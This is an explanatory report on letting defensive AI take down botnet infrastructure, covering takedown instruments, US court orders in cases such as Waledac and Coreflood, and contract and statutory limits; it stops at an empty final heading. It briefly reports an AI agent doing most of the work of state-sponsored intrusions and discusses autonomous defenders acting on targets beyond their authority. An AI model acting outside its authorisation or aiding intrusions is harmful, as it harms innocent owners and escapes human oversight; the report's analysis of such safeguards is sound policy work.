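# Letting defensive AI take down internet infrastructure without human approval: legal authority, harm to innocent parties and liability

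## What a takedown is and what it means to automate one

A takedown is any action that stops a domain, address, server, account or infected machine from serving an attacker. The usual target is a botnet, a network of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. Courts, police forces and companies have been taking down botnets and malicious domains for more than fifteen years. In August 2026 the US Justice Department announced court-authorised seizures of the domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used against critical infrastructure (US Justice Department, 2026). Days later American and European authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003 (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). In November US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. They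 blame it for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*).

Automating a takedown means letting software do some or all of this work without a person approving each action. Whether an AI system should have that power depends heavily on the kind of takedown, because the term covers actions as different as blocking traffic at an office firewall for ten minutes and deleting files on a stranger's computer.

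### An invented botnet

Suppose a criminal infects 20,000 home and office computers and needs a way to send them instructions. The criminal buys a .com domain from a registrar, a company that sells domain names, and the registrar enters it with the registry, the operator of all of .com. The criminal then rents space on a server from a hosting company and points the domain at the server's IP address, the number other machines use to reach it. Every ten minutes, each infected computer, or bot, looks up the domain, connects to the server and collects its instructions, which might be to send spam, flood a website or install ransomware. The server that hands out the instructions is called the command-and-control server.

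To save money, the hosting company has put the websites of 300 small businesses at the same IP address. The criminal also has backup ways to reach the bots. The malware contains a formula that produces a new list of domain names every day. If the main domain stops working, the bots try the names on the list, and the criminal needs to own only one of them. An account on a public file-sharing service also holds a backup address. Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, describe name-generating formulas, rapid changes of IP address and servers spread over several regions as ordinary ways for a botnet's operators to survive.

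### Where a defender can cut it

| Instrument | Who can carry it out | Whose property it touches | Reach | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain suspension or transfer | Registrar or registry | The domain holder's name and every service that uses it | Worldwide | Easy for a suspension; a transfer needs the new holder to hand the name back |
| Sinkhole | Registry or registrar, with a defender to run the server | The domain holder's name; data about the victims | Every bot that uses the domain | Restore the old record |
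| Address block | Any network operator, for its own traffic | Everyone who shares the address | Only the networks that apply the block | Remove the rule on each of those networks |
| Server seizure | Police or the hosting company | The host's equipment and all its tenants' data | Everyone who uses that server | Slow once the hardware has left the building |
| Account suspension | The company that provides the service | The account holder's access and data | One service | Easy while the company keeps the data |
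| Command to infected machines | Whoever controls the command channel | The victims' own computers | Every bot that connects, in any country | Possible for a pause, hard for a deletion |

ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, lists the options for domains in its voluntary *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats*. A registry can refer the matter to the registrar, or it can lock, hold, redirect, transfer or delete the name itself. A lock prevents changes to the domain's record, but the name keeps working. A hold, the usual form of suspension, removes the name from the registry's master file so nobody can look it up. ICANN says one benefit of a hold is that it is easy to reverse.

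A suspension that is easy to reverse can still do harm while it lasts. Email, databases and even other people's domains may depend on the suspended name, according to *DNS Technical Abuse* (2020), guidance from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a forum of governments, companies and civil society groups. Suspension also takes effect worldwide, so the network's companion guide, *Effects of Actions at the DNS Level* (2020), accepts it only for a particularly high level of abuse or harm. The guide adds that a suspended website stays reachable by its IP address. Suspending the invented botnet's domain would therefore not affect a bot with the server's address written into its code, and it would cut off the other bots only until they tried the spare names.

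A transfer gives someone else control of a domain name that other people may rely on. This happened to innocent customers of the No-IP service when Microsoft took control of its domains in 2014. Guidance on deletion conflicts. ICANN mentions "additional burdens" in restoring a deleted name, while the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network says a mistaken deletion cannot be undone. Timing may explain the difference, because once a deleted name goes back on sale, anyone can buy it, including the attacker.

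A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive traffic meant for an attacker. The registry changes the record of where the domain points, and the bots then connect to the defenders' server, which logs their addresses so that someone can warn the owners of the infected machines. According to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, registries and registrars generally redirect a domain only when police or a court formally require it. In the same guidance, the network states that redirection does not stop ongoing abuse. That seems inconsistent with how botnets work, because a bot that reaches the sinkhole gets no orders from the criminal. A registry can also create the domains on the botnet's daily list of spare names before the criminal does, sometimes thousands of them, but it needs a contractual waiver from ICANN.

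Sality's bots communicated directly with one another, so there was no central server to redirect traffic from. Martin reports that the security company CrowdStrike had to reverse-engineer the malware before it could use those connections to disrupt the network and cut off more than 15,000 machines.

Address blocking needs no registry. A network operator sets its equipment to drop traffic to or from an IP address, and operators share lists of bad addresses so that others can block them too. In the invented case, the block also makes 300 small businesses unreachable for everyone whose provider uses the list. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, consider an address like this, which carries both hostile and legitimate traffic, and suggest that it may be better to block only the hostile traffic or to work with the address's owner. A criminal who changes addresses quickly may be gone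 before the block takes effect, so that it affects the next user of the address instead.

Seizing the server, or having the hosting company switch it off, also takes down everything else that runs on it. The effect tends to last. Ife and colleagues cite an earlier study of spam in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, while those that included a seizure did best over the long term. Account suspension is narrower. The file-sharing service closes the account the criminal is using, under the terms accepted at sign-up. This affects nobody else unless the criminal stole the password to an innocent customer's account.

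The most intrusive option is to send commands to the infected machines. In April 2011 American authorities did this to Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers. According to Denning and Strawser, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, and the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium replaced the criminals' servers with its own, which sent a stop command to each bot that connected. The malware restarted at every reboot and received the same command each time. The government chose not to delete it, partly because deletion might have damaged the computers.

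Later operations went further and altered victims' own machines. *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig, 2021) examines two from 2021. The FBI, under a warrant, deleted web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control) from American mail servers whose owners had not removed them. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office and its partners quarantined the Emotet malware on victims' machines and changed its settings so that it connected to a server for gathering evidence. Neither operation seems to have done much damage, but Herpig points out that such an operation could if defenders tested a clean-up tool on the latest version of some software and then ran it on machines with an older one.

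### One's own network, a customer's service, a stranger's machine

A bank that lets software disconnect an infected laptop is acting on its own network. Denning and Strawser call this an internal defence and assume that owners may do most things on their own equipment if they respect the law and their contracts. Anyone who loses work as a result is an employee and knows whom to call.

When a hosting company switches off a customer's server, it owns the hardware, but the website and the income from it belong to the customer, who consented only by accepting the terms of service. A registry is one step further from the domain's holder, whose contract is with the registrar. ICANN explains that this is why a registry's first response is often to refer the matter to the registrar. ICANN also distinguishes domains that an attacker registered from legitimate sites that an attacker broke into. The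 owner or hosting company of a hacked site is better placed to fix the problem than anyone who can only switch off the domain name.

Stopping a bot on a dentist's reception computer means acting on a stranger's machine. Denning and Strawser call such action noncooperative if the owner has not agreed to it, though they argue that any user would prefer to have the malware stopped. Herpig agrees that the owner would probably approve, but says a defender cannot treat that as consent. Private companies have little legal room to do this anyway. Denning and Strawser quote Justice Department advice that victims should not try to access or damage other systems that seem to be involved in an attack, because doing so is probably illegal. A single command to a botnet can also reach machines in many countries, each with its own laws.

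An automated system's success in one of these settings is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. For example, a system that has quarantined its owner's laptops well for years has never had to determine who else depends on a .com domain.

### Who decides, and at which step

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene, so people find out afterwards from a log or a complaint. A system that acts without case-by-case approval needs standing authority, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions.

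The value of on-the-loop supervision depends on how much time the supervisor has to stop or reverse an action. A supervisor who notices a wrongful domain hold after ten minutes can lift it, but can't recall a delete command that 20,000 machines have already carried out. For deletions, a human on the loop may in practice have no more control than one out of the loop.

A takedown also contains more than one decision. Someone or something has to:

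- detect the bots' traffic;
- attribute it, which here means establishing that the domain serves the criminal and is not, say, a hacked clinic's website;
- choose an instrument;
- authorise its use;
- execute it;
- restore whatever should not have gone down.

A defender can automate any of these steps and leave the rest to people. The Coreflood takedown in 2011 was already partly automated. By Denning and Strawser's account, people analysed the malware, worked out what a stop command would do, obtained the court order and swapped the servers. Software then sent the stop commands without human involvement. Governments have been slowest to give up authorisation. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted companies may act against foreign cybercrime groups only with written government approval of each operation.

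Automating one step of a takedown changes the work at the next. If software detects malicious infrastructure, attributes it and chooses what to take down, then sends one reviewer 400 proposed takedowns an hour, the reviewer has nine seconds for each. A human still reviews each one, but the software is making most of the decisions.

### The argument from speed

The case for removing that reviewer starts with the speed of attacks. In 2025 a group that Anthropic assessed to be Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write in *When AI Agents Attack* that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and compressed months of skilled effort into days. By April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without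 human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite that result and expect agents to pursue thousands of targets at once, tailoring the attack to each. They warn that defences that wait for human analysis may soon stop working. By comparison, ICANN encourages registries to respond to a report within 24 hours of acknowledging it.

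Denning and Strawser accepted the core of this argument well before AI agents existed. They argued that if an attacker is about to make a power generator explode, an automatic response that blocks the attack without unnecessary harm is morally better than a manual one that comes too late. But they also held that some defences carry too great a risk of harm to automate, even where a manual version would be useless.

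The argument is much stronger for some takedowns than for others. Seconds matter when an intruder is moving through a bank's network, but Coreflood had run for seven years and Sality for more than twenty when the authorities acted, and another afternoon of review would have done little harm. Infrastructure takedowns become urgent mainly when an attack is under way or when the operator changes domains and addresses faster than anyone can approve the paperwork. AI may also make some takedown methods less useful, however fast they are. Mittelsteadt and colleagues foresee malware that needs little or no command-and-control, so defenders would have no domain to suspend and could only clean infected machines that belong to other people.

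The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published on 6 March 2026, commits the administration to adopting agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision) "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". *When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security, interprets this as a shift from using AI as a security tool to using autonomous agents for both defence and offensive disruption. The strategy does not define disruption or set a rule on whether a person must approve an agent's actions.

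## How courts authorise takedowns

An American judge can authorise a takedown in a civil lawsuit or in a criminal investigation. A company can only bring a lawsuit. It sues a botnet's operators, usually without knowing who they are, and asks the judge to order a registry or hosting company to disable their domains or servers. Prosecutors can also sue, under laws against fraud and wiretapping, or apply for warrants to seize domains and servers or to access infected machines remotely.

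### A company sues: Waledac

On 22 February 2010 Microsoft sued the operators of Waledac, a botnet that it believed could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Microsoft used a sealed temporary restraining order to shut down more than 270 web addresses. This was reportedly the first use of the tactic against a global malware attack, according to the ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*.

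Microsoft did not know who operated the Waledac botnet, so it named the defendants as John Does 1 to 27. Fox News reported that the complaint accused them of breaking federal computer crime laws. A private plaintiff also has to show that it was harmed itself, and Microsoft had figures for the spam sent to its Hotmail users. Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* put the number of Waledac spam emails sent to Hotmail accounts between 3 and 21 December 2009 at about 651 million. In a similar case ten years later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) lists among Microsoft's claims the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and the Lanham Act, which protects trademarks. It also lists trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable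 property.

Microsoft asked for an ex parte order, which a judge grants after hearing only the side that asks for it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65 allows this when sworn facts clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the court can hear the other side. The applicant must also certify in writing what it did to give notice and why the court should not require more. Slides on the Waledac case in ICANN's archive explain that secrecy is needed because an operator who gets notice can move the botnet and destroy evidence. According to the *United States’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion*, which the Justice Department filed in 2015 against the gang behind the Dridex banking malware, the gang could update nearly its entire botnet within 24 hours and had done so after an earlier takedown of a different botnet.

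Judge Leonie Brinkema granted Microsoft's request the day it arrived, with both the suit and the order under seal. Microsoft sued the criminals, but the order took effect through Verisign, the .com registry, which held all 277 domains, according to Computerworld. According to slides in ICANN's archive, 70,000 to 90,000 computers were cut off from the botnet.

The order was temporary, and the court gave the domains' holders two weeks to appear and defend them, but the operators never appeared. On 3 September a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant fails to answer, and allowed 14 days for objections, as Prince (2010) reported in *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet*. On 27 October the court issued its final judgment and ordered the transfer of the domains to Microsoft, according to a note added to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac*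 (2010). Microsoft had gained permanent control of the domains in eight months, without the operators ever contesting its evidence.

Later orders covered more than domains. In Microsoft's case against the ZeroAccess botnet, a Texas court also ordered 45 American internet providers to block their customers from connecting to a list of IP addresses.

### The government sues and seizes: Coreflood

The government used the civil and criminal routes together against the Coreflood botnet in April 2011. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* announced a civil complaint, criminal seizure warrants and a temporary restraining order. The complaint relied on two sections of the federal criminal code. Section 1345 lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop certain kinds of fraud, and section 2521 does the same for illegal interception of communications.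 Coreflood's operators did both by capturing people's banking details and using them to steal.

According to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), agents seized five Coreflood command-and-control servers under search warrants on 12 April and took the domains under a seizure warrant. The restraining order then allowed the government to send a command to stop Coreflood from two replacement servers, but only to computers in the United States. The computers' owners had no say beforehand, but the FBI promised to tell those it could identify how to opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Government Takes Down Coreflood Botnet* (2011).

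The victims the FBI could identify included three airports, a police department, five banks or financial institutions and about twenty hospitals or health care companies. A faulty stop command could have reached all of them. But one hospital network, which found the malware on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, told the FBI that the pause had given it time to investigate and repair the damage.

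Within ten days, the daily number of signals from infected American computers fell by nearly 90 per cent. Signals are an imperfect count of machines, since one computer can restart several times a day and another may stay switched off. Signals from abroad, where nobody sent the stop command, fell by more than 75 per cent. This suggests that much of the decline came from measures less intrusive than the stop command. The government credited antivirus companies, which could catch up once the malware stopped updating itself, and victims who disconnected or cleaned their machines after a warning.

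The government told the thirteen unnamed defendants about the case only after it had acted. It emailed the court papers to their last known addresses, sent copies by courier where it had a plausible street address, and posted everything on official websites. None appeared, and the government argued that its sworn declarations were therefore enough to continue the order. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports that the court granted a preliminary injunction. The government asked each victim for written consent to remove the malware altogether rather than pause it.

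### One warrant for many machines

By 2021 the FBI was deleting malware from computers without asking their owners. A 2016 change to the rules on search warrants had made this much easier. Until then, a magistrate judge could normally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. The Justice Department complained that a large botnet investigation might need action in all 94 federal districts, and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains the amendment that followed, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. It lets a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred issue a single warrant for remote searches across the country. The investigation must concern a violation of the hacking law's provisions on damaging computers, and the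 damaged computers must be in at least five districts.

The rule allows agents to search computers and to "seize or copy" information on them, but it does not mention deletion. Prosecutors justify deleting malware by treating it as property used in a crime, which agents have always been able to seize with a warrant, and treating its removal as the seizure.

In April 2017 the government made early, cautious use of a Rule 41 warrant against Kelihos, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers. The federal court in Alaska issued the warrant along with civil orders. The Justice Department said the warrant allowed it to redirect infected computers to a substitute server and record their IP addresses, so that internet providers and others could help the owners remove the malware.

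The 2021 removal of web shells from mail servers went further. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state had installed them through previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software, and many owners had not applied Microsoft's patch. Under its warrant, the FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. CyberScoop quotes the Justice Department as saying the command would delete only the web shell, identified by its unique file path. The legal scholar James Dempsey called this crossing a Rubicon, because the government had entered the computers of people who were not suspected of wrongdoing and told them only afterwards, if at all.

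Dempsey's remark appears in Edgar (2024), *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, which also examines a later case. In early 2024 the Justice Department revealed that the FBI had used a botnet's own commands to delete malware from hundreds of small office and home routers. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon had been using the routers to hide its traffic. Magistrate judges in Houston authorised the operation through four almost identical warrants, which covered any infected router in the United States. The judges also let the FBI wait up to 60 days before notifying the owners.

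A warrant of this kind can disrupt a botnet without covering every victim's machine. The FBI removed malware from the smaller group of hacked devices that relayed commands to the rest of Cyclops Blink, a botnet that prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence. According to the Justice Department, this cut off the thousands of ordinary bots from their controllers without the FBI accessing them.

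### Sality and Gootloader

Sality had no such layer. Each bot kept a list of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they still responded. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company exploited that check on 31 August 2026 to remove the real entries from the lists and insert its own sinkholes. It contacted publicly reachable machines directly. Most of the others were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike waited for them to contact a sinkhole before clearing their lists. Sality infected 11 million devices over its lifetime, according to Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026), and the machines isolated by the operation were a small remnant of that total. The malware is still on those machines, and their owners need to remove it. The operator remains at large, and Martin reports that it is unclear whether the operation will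 prevent an attempt to rebuild.

The legal basis for the Sality takedown is less clear than the technique. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that the government seized domains in the United States and collaborated with CrowdStrike, which carried out the sinkhole operation. It cites no court order for the seizures or the sinkhole operation. CrowdStrike compares its method to those used against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017, but the government had court orders in both of those cases. The announcements do not say who authorised a private company to change data on thousands of strangers' computers around the world.

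The US government did cite court authorisation for the Gootloader takedown in November. Criminals spread this malware through fake legal documents on hacked WordPress sites, so removing it meant altering websites that belonged to innocent people. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) refers to warrants unsealed that week. It says the malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and puts losses from the related ransomware attacks at about $28.8 million. According to Europol figures in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026), police took down 14 servers and 218 domains and cleaned up 681 infected websites. The American count of more than 100 cleaned servers probably differs because one server can host many websites and because Europol counted the work of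 nine countries.

American orders have limited reach abroad. In July 2026 the FBI put a seizure notice on netnut.com, a domain of the NetNut proxy network, which had turned more than two million consumer devices into relays for other people's traffic. NetNut's main commercial domain, netnut.io, stayed up for a time, and some observers thought the FBI had seized the wrong one. Other experts explained that a different registrar and jurisdiction can slow a seizure, as Poireault (2026) reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*.

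### What the judge can and cannot check

A judge who receives a warrant application decides whether sworn evidence shows probable cause, which is a fair probability that the property is connected with a crime and that agents will find it where they say. The Congressional Research Service places this standard above reasonable suspicion but below "more likely than not". The warrant must also meet the Fourth Amendment's particularity requirement by describing exactly where agents may search and what they may seize. If the application meets these tests, the judge must issue the warrant.

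In a civil case the judge has more discretion. A private plaintiff normally must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour granting the order. The Justice Department argued in the Dridex case that the government need not prove irreparable harm or public interest, because Congress had already settled those questions when it passed the fraud and wiretap statutes. The department acknowledged that courts disagree about whether it must show only probable cause or prove that the violation is more likely than not.

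Applicants must justify secrecy separately from the takedown itself. A civil applicant who wants an order without notifying the defendant must satisfy Rule 65. Prosecutors who want to delay notice of a warrant must give the judge reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could have an adverse result, and the delay should generally not exceed 30 days.

None of these tests requires a judge to consider whether the operation will work as planned. Edgar points out that the judge in the Volt Typhoon case was not responsible for asking whether the operation would be effective or what might happen if it went wrong. A civil judge may ask these questions, but may have very little time. The Coreflood court issued its restraining order and two supplements on a single day. A civil judge also has only the applicant's engineers to rely on, and cannot check their sworn statement that a stop command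 is harmless by trying it on a hospital's computers.

In its Dridex memorandum, the Justice Department told the court that injunctions had "in all cases" stopped hackers without infringing the privacy or property of other parties. A year earlier, however, Microsoft's court order against No-IP had cut off innocent customers. An opposing party would probably have pointed this out, but none was in court. The department also blacked out its technical plan in the public version of the memorandum, so outside engineers could not assess it even afterwards.

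### Objections and replies

Due process normally means that people get notice and a chance to answer before a court takes their property. The Waledac order drew complaints on this ground within days. TheDomains (2010), a domain-name trade blog, argued that Microsoft should have contacted one of the domain holders in advance, and questioned the company's reasons for sealing the file. It also pointed out that a holder who could not afford to travel to Virginia within two weeks would lose the case.

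Defenders of ex parte orders argue that they only postpone the hearing. The restraining order preserves the status quo until the judge can consider a longer injunction, and by then the applicant has notified every affected party it can find. When the Justice Department (2016) announced the takedown of Avalanche, a network that distributed malware, it directed anyone with an interest in the seized property to a web page with the full orders. This seems fair enough for criminals, but an innocent owner has to work out why a website has vanished, find the right court and perhaps hire a lawyer, all while the site is down.

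The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes the narrower objection that even if criminals should get no warning, an honest company whose service they use should. EFF argues that No-IP could have corrected Microsoft's mistakes before the judge signed the order, and Microsoft later accepted that No-IP's owner was not knowingly involved. The objection is persuasive because registries and hosting companies learn of sealed orders anyway when they have to carry them out, so telling the intermediary a little earlier adds little risk unless there is reason to suspect it.

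EFF also doubts that such orders can bind registries. Under Rule 65, an ex parte order binds only the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and a registry that sells names to the public is none of these. The government can partly answer this objection because section 1345 lets a court "take such other action" as it needs to prevent continuing injury. But only the Attorney General can sue under that section, so the objection is more serious for a company like Microsoft. Courts have still granted these orders repeatedly.

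In the Dridex case the department argued that redirecting a botnet is neither a search nor a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable ones. It said the government would record only routing information, in which courts have recognised no reasonable expectation of privacy, and would not meaningfully interfere with anyone's possession of a computer, since the machine would work as before. On this view prosecutors do not need a warrant for redirection. Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, concluded that the government could act more intrusively on infected computers than it had done so far without carrying out a search or seizure. Prosecutors have not relied on that reasoning for deletion. They obtained warrants for the web shells and the routers, and in the Kelihos case even for redirection.

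Edgar objects that the warrants have become too broad. The Fourth Amendment's framers wanted to prevent general warrants, which let officials search wherever they liked. A warrant for every infected router in the country names no owners or addresses, and neither the judge nor the FBI knows where the machines are. The routers belong to victims, and the warrant's purpose is more to clean them than to investigate a crime. Edgar worries that if prosecutors can delete any code they say someone used in a crime, they might one day use the same theory against file-sharing programs or encryption software.

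The government replies that its warrants are particular because they specify the code it will delete and the kind of device it will enter. For example, agents could identify exactly what to remove by the web shell's file path, even though they had not met the owners. Edgar does not dispute the results, and writes that the operations have apparently had no negative consequences. The proposed remedy is a dedicated law that would allow remote clean-up of hijacked devices only if the operation left their legitimate functions alone and copied no other data. Judges could seek independent technical advice beforehand, and the government would have to audit each operation and report its mistakes to the court.

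### What the safeguards would require of an automated system

Courts already let software act without a person approving the action on each machine. In the Coreflood case, software sent stop commands automatically. In the Houston warrants, judges authorised action against routers that nobody had yet located. These orders resemble standing authority, although people still chose the class of actions and vouched for the evidence.

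The oath requirement keeps at least one person involved, because software cannot swear to anything. An agent or engineer would have to understand the system's evidence well enough to swear to it under penalty of perjury. A confidence score would not be enough, because the Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be reduced to percentages. A system that gave a domain a score of 97 per cent would also have to supply the facts behind the score, such as which infected machines contacted the domain and what instructions they received.

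Particularity would require the system to check every target against the description in the order immediately before acting, and leave alone anything that does not match. This check is easy for a file at a known path but hard for a description like "infrastructure associated with the botnet", which would leave the model to decide what the order covers. The system would also have to respect the order's geographical limits, as the Coreflood servers did by responding only to computers in the United States, and stop when its authority expires, generally after 14 days for a Rule 41 warrant.

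To justify secrecy, the system would have to give a separate reason for each party it proposes to keep uninformed, whether the criminal or the intermediary. It would also have to record every machine, domain and address it touched so that someone could notify the owners afterwards. EFF notes that lawyers in ex parte proceedings owe the court a heightened duty of candour. A lawyer can meet that duty only if the system reports the evidence against its conclusion, for example that 300 other websites share the targeted address.

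Edgar's proposed technical review would be harder to do for an AI system than for a fixed command. An independent expert can test a stop command on several versions of an operating system and know that every machine will receive the same one. If an AI agent writes or adapts its commands during the operation, the expert could not test them beforehand and would have to test the limits on what the agent can send.

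Court authorisation and autonomous action conflict most directly over new targets. Suppose an AI defender is working from an order that lists 277 domains and finds the botnet's operator using a 278th. It has no authority over that domain, however good the evidence. It could prepare an affidavit, but a person would have to swear to it. The Waledac and Coreflood judges both acted within a day, which is fast enough for most botnets but may be too slow for one that changes its domains every few hours. The alternative is an order that covers future domains by description, such as every name the malware's formula will generate in the next two weeks. A judge can assess that description in advance, and software can apply it without deciding who is guilty.

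## Acting without a court order for each takedown

Hosting companies, registrars and online services close accounts and suspend domains every day without asking a judge, as their contracts with customers allow. US legislation also lets companies defend their own networks, and since August 2026 the US government has been setting up a programme that would let them act against criminals' systems abroad. These rules barely address software that chooses its own targets. How much a machine may do under them depends on who must make the decision and what evidence they need.

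### Contract

A customer who rents a server or opens an account accepts terms of service, which usually let the company suspend the service for abuse. The terms rarely require a person to make that decision. If the file-sharing service in the invented case lets software close the criminal's account overnight, it is using a right it already has, and the software could close a thousand more accounts before staff arrive in the morning. Contracts allow more automation than any other source of authority, but they cover only the company's own customers. The hosting company cannot use its terms to change the registrar's records or send commands to bots in other people's homes.

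Registries and registrars for generic top-level domains such as .com have contracts with ICANN that now give them a duty, as well as a right, to act against abuse. Under amendments that took effect in April 2024, a registrar must promptly take the steps reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt abuse once it has "actionable evidence" that someone is using one of its domains for malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly sending people to a fake website) or spam that delivers any of these. A registry has a parallel duty, which it can meet by referring the domain to the registrar or by acting itself. These contracts do not cover national domains such as .de and .uk.

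The amendments set no deadline in hours and prescribe no particular measure. The company chooses its response, taking into account the cause and severity of the harm and the possibility of collateral damage. A clinic's hacked website and a domain that a criminal bought yesterday therefore call for different responses, even if both distribute the same malware. Software may make that choice, because the duty does not reserve it for a person. But a system that suspends every domain on a list of threats, without checking what else depends on each one, would not comply with the contract.

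An older clause in the registrar contract does require human review. When police or similar authorities in the registrar's own country send a well-founded report of illegal activity, someone with the power to act on it must review it within 24 hours. A registrar could therefore let software alone handle a security company's complaint, but not a police report. The rule makes more sense as a way to guarantee the police a quick answer than as protection for domain holders, because police reports are probably more reliable than those from security companies.

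Registrars also have an incentive to suspend domains quickly. ICANN can end the accreditation of a registrar that ignores evidence of abuse, and a registrar needs accreditation to sell .com names. But if a registrar suspends a domain by mistake, the customer can usually only complain or move to another company. A registrar that receives thousands of reports a week therefore has good reason to automate its response and to set the system to suspend in doubtful cases.

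### What American statutes leave to a company

A company that acts on a stranger's computer may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The text in the U.S. Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015), applies to "whoever" knowingly gains access without authorisation, and it has no exception for good motives. Sending a stop command to the dentist's reception computer means accessing it without the dentist's authorisation. It may also count as damage, which the Act defines to include making a program unavailable. The prohibition applies whether an engineer or an AI agent sends the command, although prosecutors might struggle to show that a company knowingly entered a computer that its agent chose without telling anyone.

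Other laws may also apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* notes that unlawful access to emails and texts might violate the Wiretap Act, which matters for any defender who wants to read a botnet's traffic as well as stop it. *License to Hack*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to audit even their honeypots (decoy systems that lure intruders). But a registrar that changes its own records or a network that drops incoming traffic does not enter anyone else's computer, so the hacking law is little obstacle to either.

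The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets clearer limits on what a company may do in its own defence. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on someone else's with their written consent, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) defines the term as any action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat, but excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not consented.

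Within those limits, the Act lets a company leave nearly everything to software. The company can act on a suspected threat, without anything like the probable cause that a judge would look for. The Act explicitly accepts software as a substitute for a person in one task, which is removing personal information before sharing details of a threat. The company must remove any that it knows to be irrelevant, either by reviewing the material or by using "a technical capability" that removes such information.

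Companies may share the address of a command-and-control server, and recipients may use it to defend their own systems. One bank's software could therefore detect the invented criminal's server and pass on its address, and the software of fifty other banks could block it, all without human involvement. Each bank would be blocking traffic only on its own network, but together they would make the 300 small businesses at that address unreachable from much of the banking industry.

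Written consent extends the Act's reach a little. If the dentist signs a contract allowing a security company's AI agent to remove malware from the practice's computers, the agent can do so without asking each time. Security companies already protect their clients this way. But botnets tend to consist of computers whose owners have never hired a security company, so these contracts don't cover them.

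The Act does not authorise measures outside the definition, but it does not prohibit them if they are otherwise lawful. A company therefore needs some other legal authority for anything more intrusive, and little existed before the August memorandum. Mondaq's *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* reports that no federal framework authorised private companies to conduct offensive operations, and that federal, state and foreign laws made most of them a crime.

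The 2015 Act is in force in early December 2026 but may soon lapse. It expired on 30 September 2025, and in February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until September 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further short extension runs out on 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date in late November. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants the law to limit government pressure over online speech.

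If the Act lapses again, companies can still defend their own networks, but they will lose its express protection against other laws. They will also lose its protection from liability, including antitrust claims, when they share information about threats. The uncertainty seems to have had only a modest practical effect so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers. Companies that have automated their sharing should at least know how to turn it off on the day the law expires.

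### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

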